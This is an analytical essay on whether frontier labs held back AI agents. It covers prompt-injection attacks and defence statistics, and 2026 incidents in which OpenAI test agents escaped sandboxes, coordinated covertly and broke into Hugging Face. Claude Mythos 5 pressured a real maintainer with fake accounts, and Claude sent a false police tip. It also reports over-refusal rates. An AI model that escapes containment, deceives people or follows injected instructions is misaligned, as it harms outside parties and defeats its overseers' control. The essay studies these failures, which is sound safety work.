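The labs that built agents stayed in front, but no leading lab chose not to build them, so there is none to compare them with. A lab that sold only advice would most likely have stayed close to the front in reasoning for some time but lost much of the programming market. A lab that refused to train its models by trial and error would probably have fallen behind in both.

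### Restraint that everyone accepts

Those estimates are for a lab acting alone. A lab would lose much less by holding back if its competitors accepted the same limits, because customers couldn't switch to a less restricted product.

Suppose two labs are deciding whether to sell agents. Each would most like to be the only seller, then for neither to sell, then for both to sell, and would least like the other to sell alone. Each lab does better by selling, whatever the other does, so both sell even though both would prefer that neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Bengio and colleagues argued that competition between companies and countries selects for more autonomous AI in this way, and that only global coordination can solve the problem. They hoped a useful non-agentic alternative would make agreement easier, since everyone would have less to give up.

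The labs may not all rank the outcomes this way. Anthropic seems to come closest, if Mowshowitz is right that it won't slow down alone. But a lab that believes its agents are safe, or wants them for its own research, might prefer a world where everyone sells agents to one where nobody does. OpenAI's charter makes autonomous systems the goal, so an agreement to build only tools would mean giving up the company's stated purpose.

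An agreement would also need a rule that outsiders could check. A ban on agent loops would be nearly impossible to enforce because any programmer can write one. Limits on training models to operate computers would be more practical, because few companies can train the most capable models, but inspectors would need access to work that labs guard closely. Labs could more easily agree to require human approval for certain actions in the products they host. Governments would probably have to take part in any of these arrangements, since competition law restricts rivals from agreeing not to sell something.

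An agreement to sell only tools would have to cover more than the three leading labs. If only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped selling agents, their customers would turn to the next most capable developers, including Chinese companies whose models anyone can download and run. The careful labs would then sell only tools while others sold agents, much as people once expected, but those other developers would gain revenue and experience and might catch up.

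## Whether releasing agents can be a form of caution

A company can be careful with a dangerous product by not making it or by adding safeguards. A drug company abandons a compound that turns out to be poisonous, while a car maker adds brakes and airbags and keeps selling cars. OpenAI and Anthropic treated agents more like cars, and both presented their first agents as careful releases. People who expected careful leaders to hold agents back had assumed that AI labs would treat agents like the poisonous compound.

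Any company with a product to sell can call its launch responsible. To judge that claim, we need to know what protections existed on launch day, how well they worked, and whether a bad enough test result would have stopped the launch.

### Anthropic's case for releasing early

In October 2024, Anthropic explained how it had trained Claude to use a computer and argued that releasing the ability early was safer than waiting.

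Anthropic's argument started from the claim that computer use gives a model more reach but not much more skill. Claude could already write a misleading political post, for example, and computer use let it publish one too. Anthropic therefore worried mainly about present-day harms rather than future catastrophes. Results from OpenAI's Operator three months later support the point about skill. In OpenAI's tests, the agent created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. Working through a screen had made the model clumsier. But reach matters too, because it is most of what separates an agent from a tool.

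Anthropic then checked the model against its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy is a *safety framework*, a set of rules a developer adopts that require stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. It assigns models to AI Safety Levels. Level 2 required no safeguards beyond those Anthropic already had in 2024, while Levels 3 and 4 were for models that present catastrophic risks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at Level 2 even with computer use.

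Anthropic expected later models to reach higher AI Safety Levels, and thought computer use might then make their risks worse. The company concluded that it was "likely better to introduce computer use now" and start dealing with safety problems before the stakes were too high.

The prediction about later models came true. Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.5* that by November 2025 Anthropic had a Level 3 model with a new tool for zooming in on parts of the screen. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable, the version on general sale, has extra safeguards against this.

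The argument also assumes that computer use would reach the dangerous models sooner or later, which Anthropic did not defend. Early release may well be better than late release, but a lab could also have kept computer use out of its most dangerous models. Anthropic said it wanted the ability because a vast amount of work happens on computers, which is a good reason to build an agent but not a safety reason.

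The other assumption is that lessons from a weak agent will help with a strong one. Some should, such as where to place an approval step. Lessons about which restrictions work may not, since a stronger model can find workarounds that a weaker one would never have noticed.

### Rivals, revenue and riskier versions

An early release might speed up competitors by showing them that a product works and that customers want it. Anthropic's release probably had little of this effect, since OpenAI and Google were already working on agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024), published about three weeks after Anthropic's release, cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's executives had already told staff about the January launch, and described a Google browser agent planned for December.

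A second worry is that agents bring in money that a lab will find hard to give up. This is a serious problem for coding agents, given how quickly Claude Code's sales grew, but less so for the feature Anthropic was defending, because agents that click through websites have been less popular. The Information, a technology news site, reported in early 2026 that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had peaked at about four million weekly users, or 11% of paying users, and had missed internal goals. OpenAI could probably have withdrawn the agent without losing much revenue, but three months after launching it, the company built it into a web browser.

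The harder objection is that the first release commits a lab to later, riskier versions. Customers who have a computer-using model will expect the next model to use a computer too, and each new version looks like a small step from the last. OpenAI's own risk ratings show how much the risk can grow over a series of such steps.

In January 2025, OpenAI rated Operator as low risk for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for autonomy (the ability to copy itself, improve itself or acquire resources). It rated Operator as medium risk for persuasion, carrying that rating over from GPT-4o. Under the rules at the time, OpenAI could release only models rated medium or lower after safeguards.

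Operator's autonomy rating was low partly because the agent had trouble reading and editing text on a screen. It could sign up with a cloud provider and start a powerful rented machine in 60% of attempts, but it failed at other tasks largely because of this problem. OpenAI reasoned that an agent would need to do well on all the main tasks to be autonomous in the real world. This resembles Bostrom's point that ordinary software is safe largely because it is weak. The rating could therefore change once OpenAI gave an agent a better way to handle text.

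ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, had a terminal. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model might meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so, and described the decision as precautionary. It added safeguards, including automated monitoring of the agent's output on these subjects. In May, OpenAI had still placed the upgraded Operator below High, although the two ratings aren't exactly comparable because the company had revised its framework that spring.

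By September 2026, OpenAI had announced its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top of its scale, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it to the public with stronger safeguards. Twenty months earlier, the company was selling an agent it rated low risk for cybersecurity.

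The labs can reply that they added protections as the danger grew, which is what a safety framework is for. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone but offers Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions, only to vetted customers. After one of the incidents of 2026, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra-class models wherever that work did not meet new safety rules. So the labs could still hold some things back after the first release. But they have mostly responded to danger by restricting the subjects their agents will work on, such as biology and hacking, while continuing to make the agents more capable of acting.

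### OpenAI's delay

On 7 January 2025, The Information published *Why OpenAI is Taking So Long to Launch Agents*, by Stephanie Palazzolo. It opened with a shopper who asks an agent to order a party outfit. The agent ends up on a malicious website that tells it to forget its instructions, log in to the shopper's email and steal credit card details. According to the article, OpenAI delayed launching agents because of this kind of attack, known as prompt injection.

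In *There’s a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered “Agents”*, Landymore wrote that some OpenAI employees were surprised by Anthropic's "laissez faire" approach. Anthropic had acknowledged the risk of prompt injection but mainly advised developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data. The Decoder reported that Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's co-founders, had publicly criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards and said OpenAI would have got "tons of hate" for doing the same.

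These opinions, some of them anonymous, come from a competitor that was late to the market and had reason to present its lateness as a virtue. The length of the delay is also unclear, because OpenAI had been planning a January launch since at least November. It released Operator 16 days after The Information's article.

Still, the criticism was partly fair. Anthropic had built systems to detect misuse by its customers and, with an American election two weeks away, steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites. But it left most of the precautions against prompt injection to developers.

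Anthropic was selling to programmers, though, and OpenAI to ordinary subscribers. A programmer can run an agent on an isolated machine with no passwords on it. A subscriber who wants groceries delivered has to let the agent into a real account, and probably doesn't know what prompt injection is. Anthropic limited the risk by choosing who could use its agent, while OpenAI mainly restricted what the agent could do.

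### The safeguards on Operator

OpenAI grouped Operator's risks by source. A user might ask for something harmful, the model might make a mistake, or a website might attack the model.

Operator refused 97% of illicit tasks in testing, and OpenAI blocked it from visiting sites that could enable prohibited activities. Operator also refused some legal but risky tasks, such as trading stocks. These refusals made the agent less useful. In a standard chatbot test, it refused 45% of harmless requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. On a separate set of agent tasks, OpenAI reported that wrongful refusals fell from 30% to 13% with the upgraded version in May.

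To estimate the harm from mistakes, OpenAI gave the model 100 everyday tasks without safeguards. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of them easy to undo. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI said that asking the user to confirm important steps reduced the risk by about 90%. In the company's tests, the May version asked for confirmation before every financial transaction.

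Operator also paused on sensitive sites when the user looked away, a protection OpenAI calls *watch mode*. It was less dependable in the Atlas browser, which OpenAI launched in October 2025. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which the agent kept working on GitHub and on a banking site after Willison switched to another application. Watch mode should clearly work on a banking site, but one person's quick test doesn't show how often it failed.

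Operator launched with much more protection than Anthropic's first computer-use model, but it was still known to be vulnerable to prompt injection. OpenAI's system card did not specify a failure rate that would have stopped the release.

### Why prompt injection is hard to prevent

A language model receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of a web page together, and has to work out which parts to obey. In Nolan (2025), *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas…*, George Chalhoub of University College London explained that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions on a web page, but it can't guarantee that the model will always ignore them.

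OpenAI trained an AI attacker to look for weaknesses in Atlas. In one example, the attacker placed a malicious email in a test user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

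An attack on agents can spread more easily than a scam because a thousand copies of the same agent may all make the same mistake, while a thousand people who receive a scam email may each judge it differently. An assistant that handles someone's email needs to read private data and act for the user, and Anthropic pointed out in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that these attacks are especially dangerous when an agent can do both.

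Labs now train models to resist these attacks and add software to catch what the models miss. Anthropic uses *probes* to inspect incoming content for hidden instructions before Claude acts on it. In the automatic-approval mode, a second check reviews Claude's proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones, so an attack has to get past both.

### How well the defences work

Before releasing Operator, OpenAI tested it in 31 situations where earlier versions had fallen for an attack. The model failed in 62% of them without safeguards, 47% with only warnings added to its instructions, and 23% after further training. Only one of the remaining failures seemed truly concerning, and a separate monitor caught it. In another test, the monitor missed one of 77 attacks and wrongly flagged about one in 300 harmless screens.

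A year later, persistent attackers could still often succeed. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that when the model worked through a screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The next results, from Anthropic's July and September 2026 system cards, show the percentage of individual attempts that succeeded when the model could reason before acting. The safeguards were the probes and the check on actions in the browser tests, and only the probes in the other tests.

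| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, July | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Browser, July | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Browser, September | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Desktop, September | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding, older attacker, September | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, September | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, September | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% |

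The browser results are impressive, but The Decoder's headline about the July figures, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is too strong. The September test reused attacks that people had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. It shows that Fable 5.1 could resist those attacks, but not what would happen if a skilled attacker practised against Fable 5.1 and its safeguards. Anthropic itself warned that tests based on known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

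The coding tests show how much an attack's success can depend on the attacker's skill. The security company Gray Swan trained an AI attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, then gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With the probes on, about one attempt in eight succeeded against Fable 5.1, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic called this a highly permissive test because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios. A real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts increase the chance of getting caught.

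The September tests also showed that one safeguard could interfere with another. Anthropic had added a filter to prevent misuse by customers, but it made some customers easier to attack. When a request to Fable 5.1 looked like hacking, the filter passed it to an older model, Opus 4.8, which was easier to trick. Every successful attack by the stronger coding attacker came through Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself in that test, and no attack succeeded in any of them.

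OpenAI has improved too. In its own automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, so the failure rate fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. In Gray Swan's shared test, which Anthropic reported two days before Astra's release, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1. The chance was 9.2% against the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% against most others.

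Whether one failure in 480 is acceptable depends on how many attacks there are. If that rate held in ordinary use and someone sent a malicious email to 100,000 inboxes read by agents, about 200 attacks would succeed. Willison has argued that in security "99% is a failing grade" because a motivated attacker will look for whatever gets through. That standard seems about right for an agent that can read a company's email and send replies, though it is too strict for a shopping agent that can only fill a basket.

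OpenAI has advised users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, give it narrow tasks, and check confirmation requests carefully. Willison thought it unfair to leave such security decisions to users. The advice to check confirmation requests also becomes less useful as products show fewer of them.

### Whether early release helped

Anthropic had argued that releasing an agent early would help it deal with safety problems, and its browser agent provides some evidence for this. In later tests with Claude Opus 4.5, the safeguards from the first preview, in August 2025, reduced the success rate of attacks only from 8.0% to 7.6%. By November, Anthropic had developed new safeguards that cut the rate to 1.4%. It had kept the preview small, so it could work on the weakness while few people were exposed to it.

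But the preview may not have caused the improvement that followed it. Anthropic measured its progress with simulated attacks, which don't require customers. OpenAI's AI attacker also found methods that had not appeared in outside reports or in tests by human experts.

Real users do help a lab find attacks. Fortune (2025) reported that soon after Atlas launched, people used social media to share examples of successful attacks, including one that worked through the clipboard. OpenAI can also watch for new attacks across all its users and block them quickly. But a lab can get much of this benefit from a small group of volunteers, so the benefit supports a limited preview more than it supports selling an agent to every subscriber.

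The claim that a cautious lab keeps its systems tool-like is therefore too strong. In 2024 and early 2025, a lab could release a clumsy agent to a small group, watch what went wrong, and reasonably consider itself careful. Anthropic's first release fits that description fairly well, and Operator had better protection for a less expert audience. But Anthropic's argument for acting early depended on the model being too weak to do catastrophic harm. That argument can't justify giving the models of late 2026 new kinds of access, because the labs consider those models capable of helping people make weapons or break into well-protected systems.

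## What went wrong in 2026, and what the labs then held back

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers while taking a test that had nothing to do with that company. OpenAI took more than a week to realise what they had done. In the same month, Anthropic's Claude acted against strangers during a British government test, and Anthropic later reported that Claude had also taken unwanted actions on real websites. These incidents are a harder test of whether the leading labs are cautious than a product launch is, because a company has time to prepare for a launch.

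### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 8 July, OpenAI started running hacking tests called ExploitGym on several of its models. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer, where it had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The agent was supposed to have no internet access and no contact with other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents had fewer safeguards than the company's products because the tests were meant to find out what the models could do.

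Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and nearly all the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for agents in other sandboxes, and some reached the internet. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task without solving it. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the code, so they looked for information about the scoring. Some thought Hugging Face might have it. They found login details left exposed online, and over the next few days got deep into the company's systems.

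Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 agents joined the attack. A few refused, including one that called the others' conduct "clearly unethical". The agents were trying to get around a check that the scoring program never made, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

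Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. The company reported that the attacker had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but it had found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. It still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. OpenAI later said that its agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. The agents also took full control of a group of research computers at OpenAI, but did not affect its customers' data.

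Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, after the agents had moved on to the company's own network, and staff connected the two events the next day.

OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. OpenAI also had software that reads agents' written reasoning and flags misconduct. It ran this software on most of its internal coding agents but not on these tests. The company later concluded that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before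 the agents breached Hugging Face.

No lab can foresee every flaw in a sandbox, and the agents exploited some that nobody had known about. The lack of monitoring is harder to excuse, because OpenAI already used monitoring on routine programming but left it out when it asked capable models to hack with reduced safeguards.

The outside investigation can't establish how careful OpenAI was. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, took no payment, spent six days on site and reported no important redactions beyond those they had marked. But Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, noted that the agreed scope covered only the agents' behaviour around the attack and excluded the safeguards and OpenAI's response. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, although the company had little reason to invent evidence against itself.

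None of this happened in a product on sale. An internal research model did most of the damage, and Greenblatt estimated that roughly 5% of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a safer configuration. OpenAI found that giving a model ChatGPT's usual instructions and scaffold could make it over a hundred times less likely to attack the surrounding systems in these tests. That is reassuring for ChatGPT's customers, but it also means that much of the product's safety came from parts that OpenAI had left out of its tests.

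### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models for dangerous abilities. In July, it asked Claude Mythos 5 and several other models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and ran them without some of their usual safeguards.

Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty". The maintainer did not accept the code.

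According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. Agents had acted outside the exercise in 10 of 122 runs across all the models. AISI found no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 also often decided, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, so the problem was not unique to Anthropic.

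AISI ran this test, so Anthropic was not responsible for its lack of containment. *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the institute's admission that its design choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) points out that neither model involved, Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale in the form AISI tested.

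Anthropic's next decision reflects less well on it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported in September that the company had released the successor model without giving it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI's containment had been poor, which might be a reason to wait for a safer test but is a weaker reason to release the model without one.

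### Claude on real websites

Anthropic also searched its own records, and by 30 July it had found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

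The fourth case dated from January, and the first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other cases as serious.

In October, Anthropic reported a further set of milder incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. But in one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

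These incidents were the least harmful and the closest to ordinary use. Some happened during Anthropic's internal work rather than in tests. An agent that can file an expense claim can also send a false tip through a web form, which takes no hacking skill.

A lab that sold only tools could still have had most of these accidents if it trained and tested agents in-house. Karnofsky and the writers who followed him were mainly concerned with what developers would release or run on purpose, but the most serious incidents in 2026 came from agents that developers were still studying.

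### Pauses, disconnections and delays

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Three weeks later, OpenAI announced its first pause (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened its security, and it moved staff to safety work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI wrote that the work had come at "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

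Anthropic had slowed down too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had paused training in some environments while it improved monitoring and isolation. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams had stopped developing new features.

Some people in the industry credited the employee letter with the pauses, according to Fortune (2026). A well-known commentator who writes as Roon called the pauses a possible success for the letter but asked the labs to act "proactively" next time, before they lost control of anything. The letter may have made a pause easier to announce, but both labs tied their measures to the incidents, and OpenAI also cited the abilities of its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra.

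Despite the August work, there was another escape on 20 September, when a research model at OpenAI got out of a restricted training environment and onto the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* also said in its headline that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI then cut its frontier training off from the live internet, as Campbell reported on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). It built an offline environment for its models and used its strongest ones to search for ways out of it. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, OpenAI can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The job stops automatically if monitoring detects that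 a model has reached the internet.

Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It also added a *classifier*, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, to watch for agents trying to escape a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

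On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. It wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced the passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable, and would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

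### What the measures limited

The measures limited when a lab could train or use a model, who could use it, whether it had a live network connection, and how far it could choose and carry out its own actions. Only the last kind of limit would make a system more like a tool.

| Measure | When | What it limited |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | August 2026 | Timing |
| Anthropic paused some training and new product features | Summer 2026 | Timing |
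| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Timing, and possibly agency |
| Anthropic suspended live internet access in internal evaluations | October | Network connection |
| OpenAI ended live internet access in frontier training | October | Network connection |
| Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.2 only to approved organisations | November | Access |
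| Anthropic held back general release of new frontier models | November | Access |
| Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run | November to January | Timing |
| Anthropic began waiting 14 days before using new models for capabilities research | November | Timing |

The September pause may have come closest to limiting agency. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written summary of a news report, says OpenAI also stopped its top models from using tools. This is weak evidence, but if it is correct, those models could do little except produce text, and the restriction lasted only eleven days.

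Anthropic's 14-day wait keeps a new model out of one important job, but older models can still do it. The classifier and OpenAI's 35-second stop restrict what an agent can do only when something seems to be going wrong. They make it safer to run an agent without returning its decisions to a person.

Cutting off a model's internet access during development doesn't make it less of an agent either, because it can still practise long tasks on simulated websites, and customers can connect the finished model to real ones. As a result, an office worker's browser agent may now have freer access to the internet than a more advanced model in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* gives a sensible reason: models in development may not have finished their safety training.

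Anthropic's limits on access mostly concern dangerous subjects. Customers who can't get Mythos 5.2 can still buy its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, which is just as much an agent.

Restricting a subject can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

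The incidents did not lead OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to announce that they would withdraw an agent from sale or return one to step-by-step approval. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between its two pauses. By November, Anthropic's browser agent started in automatic-approval mode by default. OpenAI did stop accepting new ChatGPT Pro subscribers in September, but *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) attributes this to a shortage of computing capacity caused by demand for Astra.

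There is a reasonable case for leaving the products alone, because the worst incidents happened in tests with reduced safeguards, and taking away a subscriber's shopping agent would not have prevented them. The case is weaker for the incidents on ordinary websites, where Claude tended to work around restrictions, a habit that could matter in a product too.

### How much the restraint was worth

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

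The two figures measure different things, so both could be right. Amodei was measuring how much ground Anthropic lost to its rivals, while the forecasters were estimating how much later dangerous AI would arrive. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and other companies' work continued during the delay, so a pause can set a lab back considerably without making anyone much safer.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted much more. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project favour pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious.

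Amodei rejects a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called one infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He proposed legislation with five parts:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the developers.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the labs with access similar to an employee's.
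- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without a break. A lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.
- Governments could slow the most advanced development and block training that was too risky.

Of these ideas, the proposed speed limit comes closest to Karnofsky's advice. It would temporarily keep people in charge of one especially consequential step, although they could still use older agents. The other four parts would let a lab build and sell agents if it met the safety requirements.

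Anthropic's support for binding rules is evidence of caution, since it trains some of the most capable models and would be among the first companies they restrained. It had also begun admitting embedded evaluators before any law required it. But the rules would also restrain its competitors, and a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. In August, Fortune (2026) had reported his complaint that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers.

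Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) raised a related suspicion about timing. In June, Anthropic had called for an industry-wide slowdown, days after it reportedly filed confidentially to go public. The timing alone proves little. A call for caution could make a company look responsible to investors, but it could also worry them, because a slowdown threatens the growth they are paying for.

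Anthropic's voluntary promises are less firm than a law would be. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which many people had read as a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, and removed some of the older requirements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objected that Amodei asserted, without much argument, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. The missed warnings in May and the two-month delay in Philadelphia are reasons to doubt that everyone will.

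The claim that the leading labs are cautious is therefore partly true. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed embarrassing failures, let outsiders investigate, and gave up research time they badly wanted. But most of their restraint followed an accident, and OpenAI had a second accident soon after its first pause. Anthropic's pretraining delay is the best evidence of foresight, because no incident forced it. The company still kept selling agents built on its current model while it delayed the next one.

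## Whether these products are agents in the sense the risk argument needs

Defenders of the old expectation can reasonably reply that the record so far doesn't contradict it. They predicted that *strongly agentic* systems would come first from less careful developers, and a coding assistant isn't strongly agentic. It fixes a bug because a programmer asked it to, and stops when the bug is gone.

The reply is right about what the expectation covered, but its strength as a defense depends on how much the agents of late 2026 differ from the systems people feared.

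### Carlsmith's three properties

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith defined the systems he was worried about by three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that "grant significant power in today's world" when done at an advanced level. His examples include scientific research, engineering, military strategy, hacking and persuasion.
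- Agentic planning: it makes plans and carries them out to achieve objectives, and it bases the plans on models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

These definitions are broader than people often assume. The objectives don't have to be simple, long-term or the same in every situation, and the system doesn't have to modify itself. Its planning can also be *episodic*, meaning that it plans when someone gives it a task and has no objectives the rest of the time. The Go program AlphaGo counts as a planner, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only the board. A system that writes a business plan on request doesn't count as a planner if it isn't choosing its words to promote an objective.

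A strongly agentic system has lasting goals of its own. Carlsmith doesn't require such goals, so a coding agent could have all three of the properties he does require while working on a programmer's bounded task. The absence of lasting goals might still make such an agent much safer, but that needs a separate argument.

### Capability, measured by the length of tasks

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra at the top of its cybersecurity scale, so the model arguably has advanced capability in hacking. But Carlsmith also required that a system automate the relevant tasks almost completely. The best-known evidence on how much work agents can do alone comes from the evaluation group METR.

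*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure called the *time horizon*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b log t − a))

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. METR fits a and b separately for each model. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p = 1/2, or equivalently log t = a/b.

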